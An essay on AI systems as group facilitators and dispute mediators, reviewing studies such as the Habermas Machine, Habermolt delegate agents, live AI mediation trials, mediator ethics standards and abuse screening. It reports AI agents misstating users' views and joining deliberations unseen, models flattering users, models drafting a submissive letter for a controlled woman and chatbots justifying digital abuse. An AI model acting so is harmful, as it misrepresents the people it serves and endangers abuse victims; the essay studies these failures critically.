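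Palomo Hernández also objects that the participants hardly deliberate. They write twice, evaluate twice, and never have to defend a reason to someone who rejects it. The machine takes their preferences as given and looks for text that satisfies them, although deliberation is supposed to help people work out what they should prefer. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly calls for AI to strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation.

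Tessler and colleagues point out that when people are kept apart, nobody can dominate the discussion, and people may be more candid because the others cannot judge them. They also accept that people in separate rooms build little trust or empathy, which may matter more in resolving a conflict than in agreeing on a document. It seems right to me to keep people apart for drafting and bring them together for resolving conflicts, but Ruth's committee doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it has a document to write and its members will go on meeting at the school gate. They could talk first and use the machine afterwards.

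People may also trust the system for the wrong reasons. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg's reply to the 2024 study. They suspect that participants saw the system as objective because they misunderstood the choices behind it, such as the ranking method. In the parents' vote, for example, Ruth might accept statement A as a computer's neutral finding, when another, equally respectable rule would have picked B.

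### People who stay away

Everyone in the 2024 experiments had agreed to take part, so the results provide little evidence about people who would rather not. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany about AI in various deliberation tasks. Respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially those already sceptical of AI.

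The respondents did not see any AI-written statements, and some might change their minds if they did, as the participants in Park's Korean mediation experiment did. But sceptics who stay at home would not see the statements, and the people who do take part may give high ratings to one that leaves out part of the community. Ratings alone would not show this, so an organiser would have to compare the people who came with the people who were invited, and offer a human facilitator to those who want one.

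### When an agent takes the member's place

Other people stay away because they have no time. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for them. An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file. It then periodically looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows the user's views well enough, even if the user doesn't know the deliberation exists. The agent writes an opinion, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The website uses the Schulze method to pick a winning statement, which can change whenever someone joins or edits a contribution.

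The Habermas Machine replaces the mediator, and Habermolt also replaces the members with agents, which makes errors harder to catch. If the Habermas Machine gets Ruth's opinion wrong, she sees the resulting statement and can criticise it. In Habermolt, her agent would rank the statements using the same wrong opinion, and nobody in the process would know her real one and be able to correct it.

Low and colleagues found signs of this problem on the site, which by May 2026 had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. They measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means two texts have the same meaning. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview with the user on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents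 that knew more about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The agents were probably presenting what was partly the language model's view as the user's. The evidence is limited, since only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may have more unusual views to begin with.

Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email invites them to check. Of the 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, 8 had ever revised one. Many of the other 83 probably never looked, though some may have been satisfied. Even when users correct their agent's memory, its earlier contributions to other deliberations don't change. An agent that joins more deliberations therefore gives its user more to check, although it is meant to save the user work.

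The site also shows that statements that represent a group well can be hard to act on. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, with two AI models as judges. The site's own voting procedure produced the statements that best represented the agents, but these scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for readiness to be acted on. A model simply instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but its statements represented the agents less well. A text that every agent can accept may therefore be of little use to a council that wants to know exactly when to close a street.

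An agent can still help a busy parent like Ruth by telling her which deliberations affect her, interviewing her and drafting an opinion for her to approve. But the agent's participation should not count as hers. A delegate that sells her bicycle too cheaply loses her some money, and she will probably notice. When agents misstate the views of hundreds of residents, a consultation looks well attended even though few people took part, and the council has no way to tell.

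### Steering a group

An AI that writes for a group could also push the group toward a particular view. The 2024 study looked for this in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. The groups discussed the same nine questions, and on several, opinion moved the same way across groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent and for reducing the number of people in prison from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit did not change.

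The better arguments may have persuaded people, or the model may have favored one side. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups whose statements leaned towards agreement with a proposal also moved towards it, and found no significant link. That is reassuring, but the estimate was slightly positive and came from only about 125 discussions, so a small effect is still possible.

More recent experiments show how persuasive AI can be. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) compared open and hidden persuasion among 3,160 people. One openly persuasive conversation shifted opinion on an economic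 policy by 21 percentage points, while a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views whenever the policy came up shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 point over eight weeks.

For a facilitator, the larger risk may therefore come from a conversation that looks helpful. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues suggested that an AI could prepare members individually before they meet, by answering questions and helping them put their views into words, but warned that this risks manipulation. If the assistant argues for a side while preparing Ruth, it could change her mind before the others have heard from her. An assistant in this role should explain the arguments on each side and leave the advocacy to the members.

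The small effect of covert persuasion is only partly reassuring, because a facilitator that writes the candidate statements can change the outcome without changing anyone's mind. As the sixteen statements showed, a model that writes mostly versions of A can make A win even under a rule that protects minorities. The bias need not be deliberate. When Chooi and colleagues let a language model write the common-ground statement, it did reasonably well for a mixed population, but much worse when all the simulated voters were conservatives, and sometimes worse than a statement picked at random.

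### The question and the final text

Much of the work in between is suitable for an AI. It can summarise opinions, draft candidates, revise them after criticism and point out where members disagree. It can also help people who would otherwise struggle to take part. Sharoff describes iDem, an EU-funded project that simplifies official language for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. In a test on European Parliament and United Nations documents, 92 to 96 percent of sentences needed simplifying. The AI should tell members that it is predicting their preferences and which voting rule it is using, since both affect whose view prevails.

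The group should set the question. In the 2024 experiments, a language model generated questions from examples that the researchers had written, and the researchers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that this takes the agenda away from the participants, and notes that one example asked whether to "further" increase taxes on corporations, which implies that these taxes have already gone up. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that the machine works just as well with questions that people choose. For Ruth's committee, "Should the council close the street?" leads to three statements about closing it, while "How can children get to school safely?" might lead to a crossing guard, which could suit all five parents. An AI can suggest both questions, but whoever picks one decides much of what the statement can contain.

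People should also ratify the text, because it is issued in their name. Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's outputs as proposals that participants can reject. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a procedure that would strengthen their ability to do so. Members could veto the whole statement or challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and each would have a basic allowance of three challenges per round. To find out where a clause came from, the system would remove a member's contribution, generate the text again and check whether the clause changes. Because regenerating text can change a clause by chance, the system would have to repeat this check several times. Nobody has yet tested the whole design with a real group.

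The members themselves have to ratify the text. An agent's approval is not enough when so few users check what their agents do. If Ruth and her ally reject the text, the AI can report that three parents support it and two do not, or hand the drafts and critiques to a human facilitator. It should refuse to send the council a statement in the name of all five.

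## Mediating between two parties

The parents on Ruth's committee wrote in private and never had to answer one another. Two people in a dispute reply to each other, often angrily, so an AI mediator has to decide when to step in as well as what to write. James Hale and Jonathan Gratch put such a mediator into live disputes for *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (September 2026).

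### When to step in and what to write

The mediator combines two language models. After every message from either party, it goes through the same steps:

1. A small, fast model (GPT-5 mini) reads the conversation so far and rates from 1 to 10 whether the mediator should step in.
2. If the rating is 7 or lower, the mediator stays silent and the other party replies.
3. If the rating is above 7, a larger model (GPT-5) writes a message to both parties.

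Hale and Gratch split the work because the larger model is slower. They tried several cut-offs on recorded disputes before choosing one. A cut-off of 7 led to more interventions in disputes that ended without a deal.

The instructions give the AI five reasons to step in: hostile language, deadlock, a misunderstanding, a demand the other side can't meet, or a request for help. They also tell it to be neutral, guide the parties towards a voluntary agreement, and let them settle the matter themselves if they can.

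The dispute is about a basketball jersey. The buyer ordered it for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one, while the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies. Each side divides 100 points among these issues according to how much it cares about them, and the mediator can see how both sides divided their points.

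If the buyer cares most about the refund and the seller about the buyer's review, they can trade one for the other and both do well. Hale and Gratch call this room for trade "integrative potential" and calculate it from the two lists:

integrative potential = 1 − cosine similarity of the two lists of points

Cosine similarity is 1 when both sides divide their points in the same proportions, and 0 when they care about entirely different issues. The score is 1 minus this similarity, so it is higher when the two sides' priorities differ more. The buyer always gave 57 points to the refund, 14 to the buyer's review, 16 to the seller's review and 13 to an apology. A seller who gave these issues 10, 80, 5 and 5 points would produce a score of about 0.64. The sellers' average points (39, 30, 16 and 15) produce a score of only about 0.08, because both sides care most about the refund.

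### What the trial found

Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people online to play the seller. GPT-4o, an older model, always played the buyer. In this scenario, talks usually fail when a seller answers an angry buyer with anger, and many human buyers never get angry enough to need a mediator. Some sellers had the AI mediator, some had a human mediator recruited the same way, and some had no mediator.

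| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance (p = .53). A trial with about fifty disputes in each group could miss a real difference of ten percentage points, so we don't yet know whether an AI mediator settles more disputes than no mediator.

The AI seemed to calm people down. Another model rated the emotions in each of the sellers' messages from 0 to 1. Negative emotion averaged 0.24 just before the AI stepped in and 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly after a human mediator's messages, or in the unmediated disputes at the points where the small model would have stepped in. The result from the unmediated disputes suggests that the sellers were not just cooling off by themselves. But the ratings are rough. They correlated moderately with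 human ratings of anger (.58) and hardly at all with human ratings of fear (.03).

The AI may also have helped the parties find better deals. The more room there was for trade, the more points the two sides earned together under the AI compared with a human mediator. This result narrowly missed the .05 threshold for statistical significance (p = .056). It also excludes disputes without a mediator, so it cannot show that the AI created more value than the parties would have on their own.

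One possible explanation is that the AI proposed more trade-offs. It could step in after every message from a party, and it suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of these openings, compared with 7 percent for human mediators. In one dispute the AI offered two packages. The buyer could apologise in return for a corrected review and a 20 percent store credit, or send the jersey back for a full refund, after which both would post neutral updates. A human mediator wrote only that "both the buyer and seller will have to make some compromises."

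The AI buyer limits what we can learn from the trial. More than half of the disputes ended without a deal, compared with about one in five when people play both sides. The buyer either was unusually stubborn or argued in a way that people don't, and the mediator had only one person to calm in each dispute. The human mediators' only training was a short page of instructions. Both kinds of mediator saw each side's priorities from the start, whereas Ruth and Sam's mediator would have to coax these out of them.

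### Earlier tests

Before this trial, researchers mostly tested AI mediators on disputes that were already written down. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) used 50 short invented disputes about things like barking dogs and lost parcels. For each dispute, people and GPT-4o chose up to three of 13 standard interventions, such as suggesting a break, and wrote a message to the parties. Judges who did not know which responses were the AI's rated its choice of intervention as good or better in 62 percent of disputes, and its message in 84 percent. They rated the AI's choice of intervention strictly better in 22 disputes and the human's in 19, and the rest were ties.

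None of the people who wrote or judged the messages had trained as mediators, and none spoke English as a first language, so the AI's fluency may have strongly influenced the judgments. Some of the human messages were also poor mediation. In one dispute, a person wanted an embarrassing picture taken off social media. The human mediator told the other party to delete it because keeping it was illegal, while GPT-4o suggested posting a picture that both parties found funny. Tan and colleagues report that people often lost marks for assigning blame or going straight to a specific solution.

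In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues used 1,782 recorded disputes about a jersey in which people had played both sides. GPT-4 read each dispute exchange by exchange, without knowing how it ended, and rated the need to step in. It could tell fairly well which talks were in trouble, as its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that failed and 3.2 in those that settled. The researchers then showed 106 people an AI's intervention and an untrained person's in the same dispute, and 71 preferred the AI's while 35 preferred the person's.

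In a second experiment, Hale and colleagues put untrained human mediators into 98 live disputes and worked out afterwards when GPT-4o would have stepped in. In the half of the disputes where the human's timing was closest to the AI's, 11 percent failed, compared with 29 percent in the other half. They take this as a sign that the AI's approach works. But if a dispute is calm, neither the human nor the AI steps in, so their timing matches perfectly and the parties probably settle anyway. A second comparison avoids this problem by leaving out disputes where the human never spoke. Talks were significantly less likely to fail when the human stepped in for the same reasons the AI would have given. This is better evidence for the AI's approach, though no AI mediated any of these disputes.

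AI mediators also write differently from people. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) compared the two in online flame wars and found that the AI's messages were much longer and harder to read, while people asked more questions. Asking fewer questions may matter more than most differences in style, because mediators use questions to learn why people want what they demand.

In *SoCRATES* (2026), a benchmark for AI mediators, language models play the disputants as well. This makes it easy to test a mediator on many kinds of dispute, but it can't show whether a real person like Sam would calm down.

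### Proposals and self-determination

In 2024, judges liked GPT-4o's messages partly because they avoided specific solutions. But in the 2026 trial, the AI proposed trades about five times as often as people did. Hale and Gratch suggest that language models may naturally tend towards this evaluative style of mediation.

The instructions could also explain much of this. GPT-4o had to write messages that fitted interventions a person had already chosen. The mediator in the trial could see what each side wanted and had to find agreements that were good for both. By contrast, Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built an AI that prepares one party for mediation and told it to ask questions rather than offer solutions. Whoever deploys an AI mediator can therefore choose its style to some extent, and should tell the parties which one they are getting.

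Whether frequent proposals threaten self-determination depends on what the term means. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), the main American code of mediation ethics, defines it as "a voluntary, uncoerced decision" in which each party makes free and informed choices about the process and the outcome. The American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution adopted the code.

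A proposal does not coerce anyone and can leave the parties better informed. Ruth and Sam cannot choose to trade a later sale of the house for Wednesday and Thursday nights with the children if nobody thinks of it. The standards list exploring and assessing possible solutions among the purposes of mediation. Human mediators differ in how much they steer. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professionals for *MedAIting with the Mediators* and found that those who handle business disputes and small claims were often directive, while divorce and workplace mediators mostly left solutions to the parties. Sophie, a divorce mediator, asked, "Who am I to be telling them how they should resolve their situation?"

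The risk comes from how many proposals the AI makes and when. If a new package arrives after every second or third message, Ruth and Sam will spend the session reacting to the AI's ideas and may never develop their own. An early figure can also anchor the talks, so that the parties judge every later offer by it. Lina, another of the mediators, described a case in which an AI suggested a settlement number and the negotiation stalled around it. Hale and colleagues add that people may trust the AI too much, especially if its first few suggestions are good.

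So an evaluative AI mediator can respect self-determination if it shows some restraint. It could ask both parties for their ideas before offering its own, and it could offer two packages instead of one, as the AI in the trial sometimes did. The Singapore Mediation Centre's guide for mediators, SMC (2026), recommends treating anything an AI generates as something to explore, not as a conclusion. An AI could ask the parties to treat its proposals the same way. It should be even more cautious about predicting what a court would do.

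Nobody has tested whether these precautions work. The trial measured deals and points, which don't show whether people felt the agreement was their own. Many mediators would not treat a deal as the main measure of success. Mae, who handles workplace conflicts and small claims, is satisfied if the two people end up with a pleasant or neutral relationship. Ruth and Sam will have to settle many small things after the mediation, so they may gain more from learning to do that than from a clever division of the house.

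### When a mediator has to stop

The Model Standards also say when a mediator must turn a case down or leave it. They use "shall" for what is mandatory and "should" for what allows rare exceptions. All the duties in this table are mandatory.

| Situation | What the mediator must do |
|---|---|
| The mediator cannot be impartial | Decline the case, or withdraw if the problem appears later |
| A conflict of interest might reasonably seem to undermine the integrity of the mediation | Decline or withdraw, even if the parties want the mediator to stay |
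| The mediator cannot do the job competently | Tell the parties as soon as practicable and act, for example by getting help or withdrawing |
| The mediator learns of domestic abuse or violence | Take appropriate steps, which may include postponing or ending the mediation |
| Anyone's conduct, including the mediator's, puts a proper mediation at risk | Take appropriate steps, which may include postponing or ending the mediation |

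The standards have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them, and they were written for human mediators. (Family mediators have separate standards, which the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts recently helped revise, with a subcommittee on technology.) But the duties protect the parties, who need that protection just as much when the mediator is an AI. For an AI, withdrawing is a refusal, and getting help can mean handing over to a person. The AI in the trial could do neither, because it could only send a message or stay silent. It would have gone on mediating however badly the talks went.

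### Impartiality

An AI has no friends among the parties, while human mediators sometimes do, or act as if they do. Caleb, one of the mediators whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed, worked on a conflict between Armenian and Central American students. His co-mediator, who shared a background with the Central American students, used Spanish slang with them on the side, then got caught up in the emotion and began telling them off. The Armenian students withdrew, and the mediation stalled.

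Partiality is harder to notice in a language model. The model may have picked up prejudices from its training text, or it may favour whoever states a position most clearly and confidently. If Sam writes long, orderly messages and Ruth writes in fragments after a late shift, the AI may understand his interests better than hers. Developers can check for this by swapping the names, or by rewriting Ruth's messages in Sam's style, and seeing whether the AI's proposals change.

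An AI can also do harm by taking everyone's side. Bergen and Kraus had 38 students prepare for a dispute with two flatmates about chores, noise and guests, 20 by talking to an AI and 18 by talking to professional mediators. The AI affirmed what the students said in 36.6 percent of its messages, compared with 18.9 percent for the mediators. Afterwards, the issues mattered slightly more to the students who had talked to the AI (up 0.20 on a five-point scale) and less to those who had talked to a mediator (down 0.36). Natalie Byrom feared chatbots would have a similar effect on separating couples. If the AI flatters Ruth and Sam equally in private, it favours neither of them, but both arrive at the joint session less willing to compromise.

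Bergen and Kraus reduced flattery by telling the AI to challenge vague answers and to ask what would happen if a flatmate saw things differently. The rate fell to 16.8 percent with 22 new students. The results do not include how much the issues mattered to these students, so it is unclear whether they also became more flexible.

The company that runs an AI mediator can have a conflict of interest. Suppose Ruth is in a dispute with her employer, who pays for the mediator and writes its instructions. Under the standards, a mediator with a conflict can usually disclose it and continue if everyone agrees. But this conflict is serious enough that a reasonable person might doubt the whole process, so the AI should decline even if Ruth says she doesn't mind. The same could apply if one company supplied both the mediator and the delegate that bargains for Sam.

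The standards also advise mediators not to accept fees that depend on reaching a settlement. Software companies may be tempted to charge this way, and Garcia Ayala and colleagues warn that an AI priced per agreement could favour whichever party is ready to decide quickly. (The human mediators in the 2026 trial earned their bonus only if the parties agreed. That is a sensible incentive in an experiment, but it would be a bad one in a divorce.)

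### Competence

A mediator must be competent enough to meet the parties' reasonable expectations, which vary with the dispute. Two strangers arguing about a jersey might expect someone to keep them civil and suggest a trade, and the trial suggests an AI may be able to do that. Ruth and Sam would expect something closer to a trained family mediator. None of the live experiments compared an AI with trained mediators in a joint session, so an AI that takes on their case can't honestly claim to be as good as one.

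Bergen and Kraus did use professionals, but only for preparatory conversations of 8 to 10 minutes. Trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts with the AI and with the professionals. The AI was better at estimating what students cared about, with a typical error of 0.61, against 0.95 for the professionals. A survey they cite found that 61 percent of mediators skip substantive preparation in family cases, so an AI that prepares Ruth and Sam separately and sends a report to their mediator may often do work that nobody does now.

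Text also leaves out much of what mediators rely on. The Canadian legal magazine Slaw's *AI in Mediation* (2026) says some of the most important information is in tone, timing and hesitation, and in what a party's lawyer does not say. A system that listens to speech might pick up some of this, but the mediator in the trial read only text. A human mediator in the room with Sam would probably know whether he meant it when he said "fine", but that is harder to tell when he types it.

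### Confidentiality

Mediators often meet each party alone, and the standards forbid them to pass on what they hear, even indirectly, without that party's consent. This limits how an AI can use private information to propose a settlement, a task it seems to do well. Suppose Sam tells the AI in private that he would accept a later sale in return for Wednesday and Thursday nights. If the AI then proposes exactly that package, Ruth can guess what he said, even though the AI never repeated it, and will have less reason to offer him an earlier sale.

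A human mediator would ask Sam for permission before raising the idea, and an AI can do the same. The AI would also need to keep the two private conversations apart, so that nothing Sam has confided affects what it writes to Ruth until he agrees. The trial did not test this, because the mediators received both sides' priorities from the experiment itself.

The law may protect the parties less when the mediator is an AI. Many American states give mediation a privilege, which keeps what people say there out of court. Illinois' *Uniform Mediation Act* defines a mediator as "an individual who conducts a mediation". If a court reads "individual" as a human being, talks run by an AI might not count as mediation under the Act, and Ruth's lawyer could try to use Sam's offer against him. Kelly, who helped shape mediation law in California, warns in *San Francisco Attorney Magazine* that a judge might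 decide the parties had lost the privilege even if a human mediator had only used AI. He thinks an AI company's promise of confidentiality might help, but is far from guaranteed to.

An AI mediator should therefore warn Ruth and Sam, before they confide anything, that a court might later see what they say. The warning will make them more guarded, which may harm the mediation, but they would have more reason to feel betrayed if they found out afterwards.

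### Consent

Self-determination includes the choice of mediator, so the parties need to know that the mediator is an AI. The sellers in the trial found out only when it was over. Those with an AI mediator spent about five minutes in an online waiting room, presumably so that they would think the software was finding them a person. Researchers can justify this with ethical approval and an explanation afterwards, but a commercial service can't, because Ruth may have signed away the house by then.

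Bergen and Kraus told their AI not to mention being an AI when it introduced itself, but to admit it if asked. That would not be enough in a real mediation. The standards forbid mediators to knowingly misrepresent a material fact, and an AI that introduces itself as "your mediator" and chats like a person gives Ruth little reason to ask.

Official advice is slowly moving towards disclosure. Slaw's *AI and ADR Neutrals* (2026) notes that most guidance covers arbitration rather than mediation, and deals more often with responsible use than with disclosure specifically. Virginia Courts advise mediators to get every party's informed consent to the technology used and to let anyone uncomfortable with it opt out. SMC supplies a statement mediators can adapt to tell parties what they will use AI for. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025)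 suggest uses for mediators, parties and institutions, subject to safeguards. This advice mostly assumes that a person is mediating with the help of a tool. If the AI runs the session, a human mediator has to be available to anyone who opts out, or at least refusing the AI must not count against them.

If Ruth and Sam get tired and tell the AI to just pick a date for the sale, they are asking it to take a different role, which their consent to mediation does not cover. Under the standards, a mediator must first explain what the change would mean and get both parties' consent. If the AI simply gives a date, it skips that step, and Ruth and Sam may treat its answer as a ruling.

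### What mediators would hand over

Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed mediators who had 13.6 years of experience on average. Sixteen were interested in an AI that would support them during sessions without taking over. Ten mentioned live support such as note-taking or suggested questions, and eight wanted AI to draft agreements. One mediator, Ivy, said that drafting can take her seven hours when a couple will go on owning a house together and decide years later who buys the other out, and she compared the resulting agreement to a flowchart.

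Some would also give AI the task of telling people that their case is weak. Sophie feels she can't say this to a client herself, but an AI could give the odds as a second voice. A mediator who tells Ruth that she would probably lose in court may seem to be on Sam's side. But Ruth may blame the mediator for the AI's forecast anyway, and the forecast may be wrong. It could also anchor the talks, as the settlement number did in Lina's case.

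Lina does not believe that a machine can replace mediators, because they have to build trust and deal with emotion. She thinks it could replace judges, who sift evidence and decide who is right. Most of the philosophical arguments for a human point the other way, since they concern the power to bind people, which a mediator lacks. The two views can both be true. An AI might be good at judging without having any right to do it, and have every right to mediate without being good at it. (Mediators also have an interest in thinking that their own job is the hard one.)

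The job is hard partly because experienced mediators sometimes depart from their training. Stephen, a mediator, described a divorce in which the husband "wanted the wife on the street." He intervened and pressed the husband until the couple reached what he considered a fair agreement. A strictly neutral AI would have let the husband's demand stand if the wife accepted it, while an AI that pushed for fairness would be imposing its own or its developer's idea of a fair divorce on thousands of couples. Garcia Ayala and colleagues sketched several AI assistants for mediators, including one, which they did not build or test, that would privately alert mediators when they stray from the agreed plan. The researchers concluded that it might interrupt when straying is the right thing to do.

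*Comparing a Human Mediator with a Mediationbot in Discernment* (2026), a draft from MIT, argues that humans should above all keep the role of discernment, which means finding the interests behind what people demand. In one example, someone who insists on a change to the office thermostat may really be upset about an uncle who died of pneumonia. The draft also argues that people reveal such things through contradictions and long pauses, and that they may censor themselves with a bot, particularly one their employer controls. It contains no data, and its byline is "AI with assistance from Mary Rowe", so its claim that humans are better at discernment than AIs is an AI's opinion.

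Bergen and Kraus's results seem to contradict it, since their AI estimated people's preferences more accurately than professionals did. But the students were role-playing, and the AI started with the topics of the dispute, which were chores, noise and guests. It did not have to discover an undisclosed fact such as an uncle's death. Some people find it easier to tell a machine something shameful, as users of the therapy chatbot Woebot reported. For now, it seems reasonable to let an AI ask the first questions and have a human mediator follow up when the answers don't make sense.

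Sophie imagines going further, with AI running the sessions while mediators read the transcripts and step in only if there is an issue. One mediator could then supervise many more disputes, but something would have to alert them in time. The small model in the trial looked for insults, deadlock, misunderstandings and unreasonable demands. If Ruth politely agreed to everything because she was afraid of Sam, the conversation would contain none of these, and the model would probably give it a low score.

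## Disputes involving violence, coercion or threats to life

If Ruth gives in to Sam out of fear, the transcript may not show it. Much of what matters in hostage negotiations and peace talks also happens outside the conversation, and a mistake can lead to deaths. An AI therefore has stronger reasons to refuse the main role in these disputes than in a quarrel over a jersey, but it can still help the person who takes that role.

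### Screening for abuse

*Detection of Intimate Partner Violence and Recommendation for Joint Family Mediation* (Rossi, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues, 2015) cites studies in which more than half of family mediation cases involved some violence between the partners. Some experts want to keep these couples out of joint mediation, because a frightened parent may accept terms that leave her in danger, such as handing over the children at her own front door. Others reply that mediation is cheaper and quicker than court, and that victims should not lose the chance to decide for themselves.

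Asking Ruth whether she consents is not enough, because she might say yes out of fear of what would happen if she refused. Both camps therefore agree that somebody has to ask about abuse first, in private.

The wording of the questions makes a large difference. Rossi and colleagues worked with a court mediation service in Washington, D.C., whose staff interviewed 741 people separately from their former partners. The researchers randomly assigned each couple one of two sets of questions. One was the service's own short list, which included "Has there been violence in your relationship?" The other was the Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns (MASIC), which covers specific acts, such as slapping, choking or pinning someone down.

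| Reported by the person interviewed | General questions | MASIC |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 38.8% | 55.4% |
| Injury | 12.3% | 36.4% |
| Fear of the other party | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| A weapon | 10.4% | 13.4% |

The difference for weapons could be due to chance. Some of the other differences arise because the MASIC covers more. For instance, it counts a scratch as an injury, while the general list includes only serious injuries. But someone whose partner has shoved her against a wall may not call it violence until she is asked about that specific act.

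Mediators often miss abuse when they rely on general questions. In an earlier study that Rossi and colleagues describe, mediators who had checked court records and asked about past conflict still missed violence in 11 of the 20 cases where a party had reported it on a specific questionnaire. Many mediators don't ask at all. *New, Free IPV Screening Tool Can Help Ensure that Mediation is Safe* (Feinstein, 2023) cites a survey in which only 11 percent of family mediators had screened for abuse or seen screening results before mediating.

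It is less clear that better questions led to better decisions. The staff turned down about the same share of couples for joint mediation whichever list they used. With the MASIC, 21 percent of all couples were both high-risk and turned down, and 11 percent were with the general questions. But the researchers defined high risk by the couples' answers, so the MASIC would have raised that figure even if the staff had turned down the same couples.

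A shorter version, the MASIC-S, gives each person a score from 0 to 24. *Comprehensive Guidance for Using the Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns-Short* (Applegate, 2024) explains the procedure. The screener sees each partner alone, preferably at least a week before the talks, and usually sees the woman first. If either scores 3 or more, the couple should generally not negotiate in the same room. If someone scores 10 or more and also reports current fear or a severe injury, the screener must refer that person to a domestic violence advocate. In a video interview, the screener checks that nobody else can hear and agrees on an emergency phrase, such as "I feel faint", that the person can use if they can't go on and can't explain why.

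Refusing also needs care, because Sam may punish Ruth if he learns that her answers ended the mediation. Applegate suggests telling him that mediation does not work for all cases and that a court would serve them both better. An AI would have to do the same. It can decline openly without telling Sam the reason, but it should not end a joint session a minute after Ruth has confided in it, because he would guess why.

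### What an AI can learn from text

An AI could ask the questions well enough. Staff of the same service asked both lists in Washington, so the extra reports came from the wording, which an AI can repeat exactly. But typed answers would not show who was typing or whether Sam was reading over Ruth's shoulder. Applegate prefers video to the telephone so that the screener can see the person's face and notice anyone coming in, and typed answers reveal even less than a voice. The AI should hand over to a human screener if Ruth answers yes, but a no should not count as clearance.

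Recognising abuse is also not enough if the AI still does what was asked. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *Same violence, different answer*, gave seven models a request from a woman whose boyfriend wanted to track her phone. She had refused, he was upset, and she now wanted help with a letter that apologised, took all the blame and promised to comply. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not write it in any of the nine languages tested. The other five wrote a letter giving in to him in 30 percent of their English replies and 80 percent of their Chinese ones. Two-thirds of these letters came with advice that called his behaviour control or something similar. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, told her "This is a form of manipulation" and then drafted a letter in which she agreed to share her location.

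The boyfriend's excuse also affected the results. The five models declined in 67 percent of replies when he said he wanted to keep her safe, but in only 45 percent when he spoke just of love or said an ex had cheated on him. An AI mediator would hear such excuses from Sam himself, who would make them as convincing as he could. The woman in the experiment described the pressure on her, but Ruth might present the tracking as her own idea, which would leave the mediator with less information.

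Private AI advisers can also make matters worse by helping an abuser justify the abuse. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, asked six chatbots to justify digital abuse in the abuser's voice. Four refused less than 1 percent of the time. The other two refused most requests, but were several times more likely to comply when the target was a partner rather than a stranger. If Sam's adviser behaves like this, Sam will arrive at the mediation with polished reasons for controlling her.

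Developers will find it hard to test whether an AI handles such conversations well, because even trained people disagree. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), three raters with a background or training in victim advocacy judged 250 chatbot replies about technology-enabled abuse. Their agreement on whether a reply respected the survivor's choices was only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

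AI can do more for a human screener who has access to other evidence. Researchers at the University of Huddersfield built a tool that looks for patterns of coercive control in large archives of messages. *AI tool predicts patients at risk of intimate partner violence*, from the US National Institutes of Health, describes a tool that reads medical records and can flag a patient, on average, more than three years before she seeks help. Its reported accuracy of 88 percent needs some caution because 86 percent of the records came from patients outside the abuse programme, so a program that never flagged anyone could be right almost as often. A flag is a good reason to talk with Ruth privately, but it is not enough to decide anything about Sam.

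### Mediation in separate rooms

Abuse does not always rule out mediation. *Intimate Partner Violence (IPV) and Family Dispute Resolution* (Holtzworth-Munroe, Beck and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial of 196 cases in which parents had reported high levels of violence. Some parents went back to court as usual. Some had shuttle mediation, in which the mediator moved between two rooms and the parents never saw or heard each other. Others met the mediator and each other by video, from separate rooms in the same building.

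Parents felt safer in shuttle or video mediation than in court, and court cases took three times as long to resolve. Yates, Shack and colleagues report in *For Family Cases Involving Reports of Intimate Partner Violence* that 43 percent of shuttle mediations and 22 percent of video mediations reached agreement. Mediated cases were also more likely than court cases to end with written limits on arguing in front of the children (44 percent versus 14 percent).

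Most of the advantages had faded a year later. In a second paper, Holtzworth-Munroe, Applegate and colleagues (2021) report no significant differences in continuing violence, satisfaction or the children's wellbeing. Parents who had used video reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those in shuttle mediation. With about 65 cases in each group at the start, the trial could have missed moderate differences, so we can't conclude that mediation is as safe as court.

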